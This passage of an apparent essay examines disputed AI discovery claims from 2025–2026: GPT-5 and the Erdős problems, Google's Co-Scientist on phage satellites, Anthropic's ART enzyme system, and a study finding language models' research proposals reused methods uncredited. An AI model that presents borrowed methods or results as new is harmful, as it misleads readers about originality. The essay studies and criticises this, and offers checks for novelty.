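The second column gives less support to the strongest claim, that models can replace scientists. People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier. Even when OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems at once, its staff picked the list, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising and moved the agents to it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Unlike chess, where the rules define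 winning, mathematics also requires people to decide which theorems are worth proving.

All of these successes also depended on quick, reliable checks, even when people rather than software did them. A model that makes progress on 9% of 4,000 mathematical problems is very useful, because its attempts at the other 91% use only computing time. The same rate would help much less in medicine, where each check requires a trial.

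## Discovery claims whose novelty was disputed

Someone has to search for earlier work to find out whether a result is new, because a proof checker or laboratory test can't show this. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, much of the argument about earlier work came only after the results were announced.

### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a public website that lists the more than one thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as solved or open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

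Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem. The mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had run thousands of GPT-5 queries to look for such papers, and the model had found them. One of the ten, problem 339, asks about sums of distinct members of certain sets of whole numbers. The answer was in a 2003 paper whose title describes it as a proof of two Erdős conjectures. Weil deleted the post.

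GPT-5 did literature synthesis well in this case. It found published solutions to Erdős problems that mathematicians had overlooked for years, so Thomas Bloom could correct the list of open problems on his website. People objected to the announcement because it treated the website's "open" label as evidence that nobody had solved the problems.

Google DeepMind later measured how often this happens. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues had a Gemini system try 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and experts graded 200 of the answers that passed an automatic filter. Of these, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were mathematically correct but answered a trivial or misread version of the question. The remaining 13 answered the question Erdős meant, but 8 of those problems already had a solution in the literature. Feng and colleagues conclude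 that most of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, rather than because they were hard. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without naming the source.

So even when a model gives a correct answer to a supposedly open problem of this kind, it is more likely than not that somebody got there first. The remaining five appear to be new. Models have since solved other Erdős problems themselves, including some much better-known ones:

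- Problem 728, about which factorials divide which others, in January 2026. Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. The original wording was loose, and people had to tell the models which version was worth solving. Searches found similar results but no earlier solution.
- Problem 281, later that month. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was correct, but a reader of Bloom's website then noticed that two theorems from decades earlier, put together, also gave the answer. The proof was new and the result nearly was not.
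- Problem 1196, in April 2026, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Liam Price, an amateur, got the proof from GPT-5.4 Pro. Specialists had worked on this problem, and Price was not in a position to supply the key idea in a prompt.
- The unit distance problem, in May 2026. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only a little faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, which disproves the conjecture.

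Seven months after correcting Weil, Bloom was among the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof and wrote a companion paper about it. The two announcements differed partly because of the model, and partly because so many people had worked on the unit distance problem that an overlooked solution was very unlikely, whereas hardly anyone had been following most of the ten problems in Weil's post.

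### How bacteria share genetic elements

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that write hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known success was on a question whose answer a few people already knew.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called satellites, spread by exploiting phages. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study a family of satellites that make their own heads, the protein shells that hold DNA, but no tails. A phage needs its tail to attach to a bacterium and inject DNA, and the tail largely determines which bacteria it can enter. The puzzle was why the same satellites turn up in different species of bacteria when a typical phage infects only a narrow range of hosts.

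In early 2025, researchers gave Google's Co-Scientist a page of background and asked why certain phage satellites are so widespread. They had already worked out the answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. The satellites' heads can join to tails from different phages, so one satellite can enter species that no single phage could take it to. Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the satellites use the tails of many phages. Penadés, one of the researchers, told the BBC he had written to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

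New Scientist then pointed to a 2023 paper by the same team, which was among the material given to the system. Its title states that this family of satellites "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Penadés agreed that everything in the answer "was already published, but in different bits", which the system had put together.

<br>

Given the 2023 paper, the inference has the same A-B-C structure as Swanson's fish oil proposal. Satellites take their tails from phages, and tails determine which species a particle can enter. The missing step is that the satellites can use tails from phages with different hosts. The wording of the question also helped, because it indicated that host range needed explaining. But other explanations were available, and Co-Scientist ranked the right one first. Penadés said that its four other hypotheses all made sense and that the team had never thought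 of one of them.

News reports often make a poor comparison between the system's two days and the team's ten years. Much of that decade went into discovering the satellites and how they spread, which led to the 2023 paper, and Co-Scientist started with most of that work already done. Penadés's estimate that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years has the same problem, because nobody could have written the prompt then.

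The only new part was a short inference that no published paper had stated. The team had already reached it, and their experiments supplied all the evidence that it is true. The case is a fairly good test of prediction because the model could not have memorised an unpublished result, although the prompt contained a good part of the answer. Google accurately presented the result as a match with unpublished findings, while newspapers reported that AI had cracked a problem that took scientists a decade.

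### What 950 agents found in virus DNA

The third case is harder because the earlier work was unpublished and the claim was much larger. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and reported that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

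*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and laboratories use them as tools. Anthropic's staff gave agents running on Claude Mythos 5 one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

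The interesting report came from an agent on a side path, which was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Each row has 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long.

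The layout resembles CRISPR, in which a row of repeats stores the short RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that it matters whether an agent can notice features nobody told it to look for. Ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts results by features chosen beforehand, so it misses other kinds of oddity. Experts who read the sequences do catch them, but they cannot read billions. An agent that notices such oddities unprompted would allow more sequences to be checked for them. The team also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

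People did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats is copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin adds that in other researchers' published data on a phage of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus probably uses them, since it makes so many. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage.

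The documents differ on how independently Claude worked, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares them. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a second phase, after the agents had filed their reports, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The agents found the repeats in the first phase, which ran without human intervention.

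### Is the function the real discovery?

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, wrote a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Harrington wants companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new mechanism. The article accepts that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate scientific work.

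The history of CRISPR supports Harrington only partly. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the first such repeats in 1987, in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and wrote that they did not know what the repeats were for. Researchers confirmed the repeats' immune function twenty years later and developed CRISPR gene editing five years after that. The later work received most of the fame, but biologists still credit the 1987 paper with finding the repeats. By the same standard, finding the structure of ART could be a discovery now, and finding its function could be another one later. Harrington's objection is about importance, though, and it is hard to dispute, because most odd clusters of genes do not prove as important as CRISPR, and the comparison in Anthropic's headline is based only on the layout.

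### Mestre's jumbotrons

The more serious objection was that someone had already found the structure. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. He and his colleagues called the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published their results. Bot Mutiny quotes him as telling the New York Times, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago."

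In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre says that the overlap extends beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." He could have meant the enzymes without the repeats, since Anthropic itself says that earlier studies had identified the enzyme.

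Mestre and his team had also used Claude heavily in this work, to write code and draft manuscripts, and he kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. Through extensions, Claude could read parts of the team's Google Drive and Slack messages. Mestre therefore asked whether later models had been trained on what he had told Claude. Buckmaster raised a similar question about OpenAI's coding tool in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

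Anthropic denied it, saying that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks the search more likely relied on a good deal of earlier knowledge and human direction, since the brief was narrow and experts had already computed the database the agents searched. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it with no help from his work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin makes a similar point, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

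The public evidence fits an independent discovery better than a leak. The repeats are visible in the DNA, the agent recorded how it noticed them, and the signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA in general. The model therefore probably did not need a hint to find them. A leak could still have affected something less visible, such as which enzyme the agent chose to examine more closely, and the record of its reasoning might not show that.

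Anthropic could test for a leak by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team noticed the repeats. If the older model flagged the same system, a leak would not be needed to explain the finding. If it did not, that could mean either that the newer model relied on a leak or that the older model was worse at the work.

Whether ART was new depends on whether unpublished knowledge counts. Anthropic seems to have been the first to publicly describe the repeats and the partner gene. If Mestre's account is right, the structure was new to the literature but not to everyone, as public-key encryption was when it was published after Cocks's secret work. Recul notes that outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of evidence because Mestre's is unpublished. Anthropic's report included measurements of the short RNAs, and it isn't clear how much of that data the Copenhagen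 team also had. Neither side says it knows ART's function.

### Copied methods in research proposals

These disputes arose because the claims were famous enough for specialists to examine them, which doesn't happen with most of what models write. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) checked 50 research proposals and papers that language models had written on AI topics. They asked 13 experts to look for copying by searching for published work that matched each document and rating how close the match was, rather than asking them how novel the ideas seemed.

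In a study by Gupta and Pruthi, experts judged that 12 of 50 AI-generated research documents (24%) either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed a large part of it. None of the 12 credited its source. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the original authors to confirm the matches. The other documents resembled existing work to varying degrees, and only a few looked completely new.

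Ordinary plagiarism software missed the models' plagiarism because it compares wording, and the models had reworded everything. Gupta and Pruthi also had a model plagiarise papers on purpose to test whether automatic detectors would find the source. Even detectors that search the literature by meaning performed too poorly to rely on.

The instructions given to reviewers seem to have mattered as much as their expertise. In the comparison by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of researchers. A reviewer who considers whether a proposal seems new relies on memory, and may not recognise a familiar method under an unfamiliar name. Having to find the nearest published paper makes the reviewer compare the steps of the two methods.

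The 24% comes from 50 documents in one field, written by models from 2024 and earlier, so it can't be taken as the rate for models in general. People often reuse methods too, and *IdeaTaste* found that human papers overlapped with earlier papers more than the proposals of one newer model did. But a researcher who borrows a method normally cites it, which shows the reader what has been added. Without the citation, readers can mistake a renamed method for a new one.

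### How to check whether a result is new

Each of these disputes turned on something that a different check would have found, or at least raised, before the announcement:

1. Search the literature. Break the claim into parts and search for each, because often one part is old. With ART, the enzyme was known and the repeats apparently were not. Search by meaning as well as by keyword, and include theses and patents. A language model is a good tool for this, as GPT-5 showed with the Erdős problems. It should have to say yes or no for each paper it cites, though, since Zyskind found that models' ordinary answers exaggerate how much earlier work settled a question. People who join the search should have the same instructions as Gupta and Pruthi's experts, to find the closest match.
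2. List everything the model was given. This covers the prompt, the attached papers, the pages it retrieved, the data and who prepared them, and any correction along the way. Where possible, take out the most suggestive item and run the model again. For Co-Scientist this would have been the 2023 paper. Removing it from the prompt would not be enough if the model had also trained on it, so a strict version needs a model with an earlier knowledge cut-off.
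3. Look for unpublished overlap. Preprints and conference abstracts are the easy part. After that, somebody has to write to the groups that published the nearest known work, who in the ART case were the people studying these enzymes in phages. If any of those groups use the model, its developer should also say in writing whether their chats or files could have reached the training data.
4. Ask several specialists whether they have seen the result before, and where. This is a different question from whether they find it interesting. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, read Anthropic's report before the announcement and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", which was a fair judgement of its interest and no evidence about what was in other people's drawers.

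The third check is the least reliable. A group with unpublished results has good reason not to tell a rival who asks about them, and a company may not want to reveal its own finding by asking. Researchers can partly protect themselves by publishing a digital fingerprint of a dated draft. This is a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents but can later prove that the file existed when the code was published. With such a fingerprint, Mestre's team could have shown what it knew, and when, without publishing early.

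Mestre asks companies for measures that would make the third check easier: clear data-retention policies, explicit rather than default consent from users, a firm separation between the data a model reads while working and the data it trains on, and controls that let an outsider verify which connected services an agent could open. At present, a researcher who suspects a leak has to rely on the company's account, and a company that did nothing wrong has no good way to prove it.

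The wording of a discovery claim should depend on what the literature search finds. Weil's post would have been true, and still impressive, if it had said that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open. Anthropic could have claimed the first public description of a structure with an unknown function. These claims are narrower, but further searching is much less likely to overturn them.

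A thorough novelty check is practical for one enzyme, or even for all 19 of the agents' reports, but much harder for OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts. Lean can confirm in minutes that a proof is correct, but it can't show whether someone has already proved the result outside its library. At one day per manuscript, a specialist would need about three working years to check the whole set for novelty.
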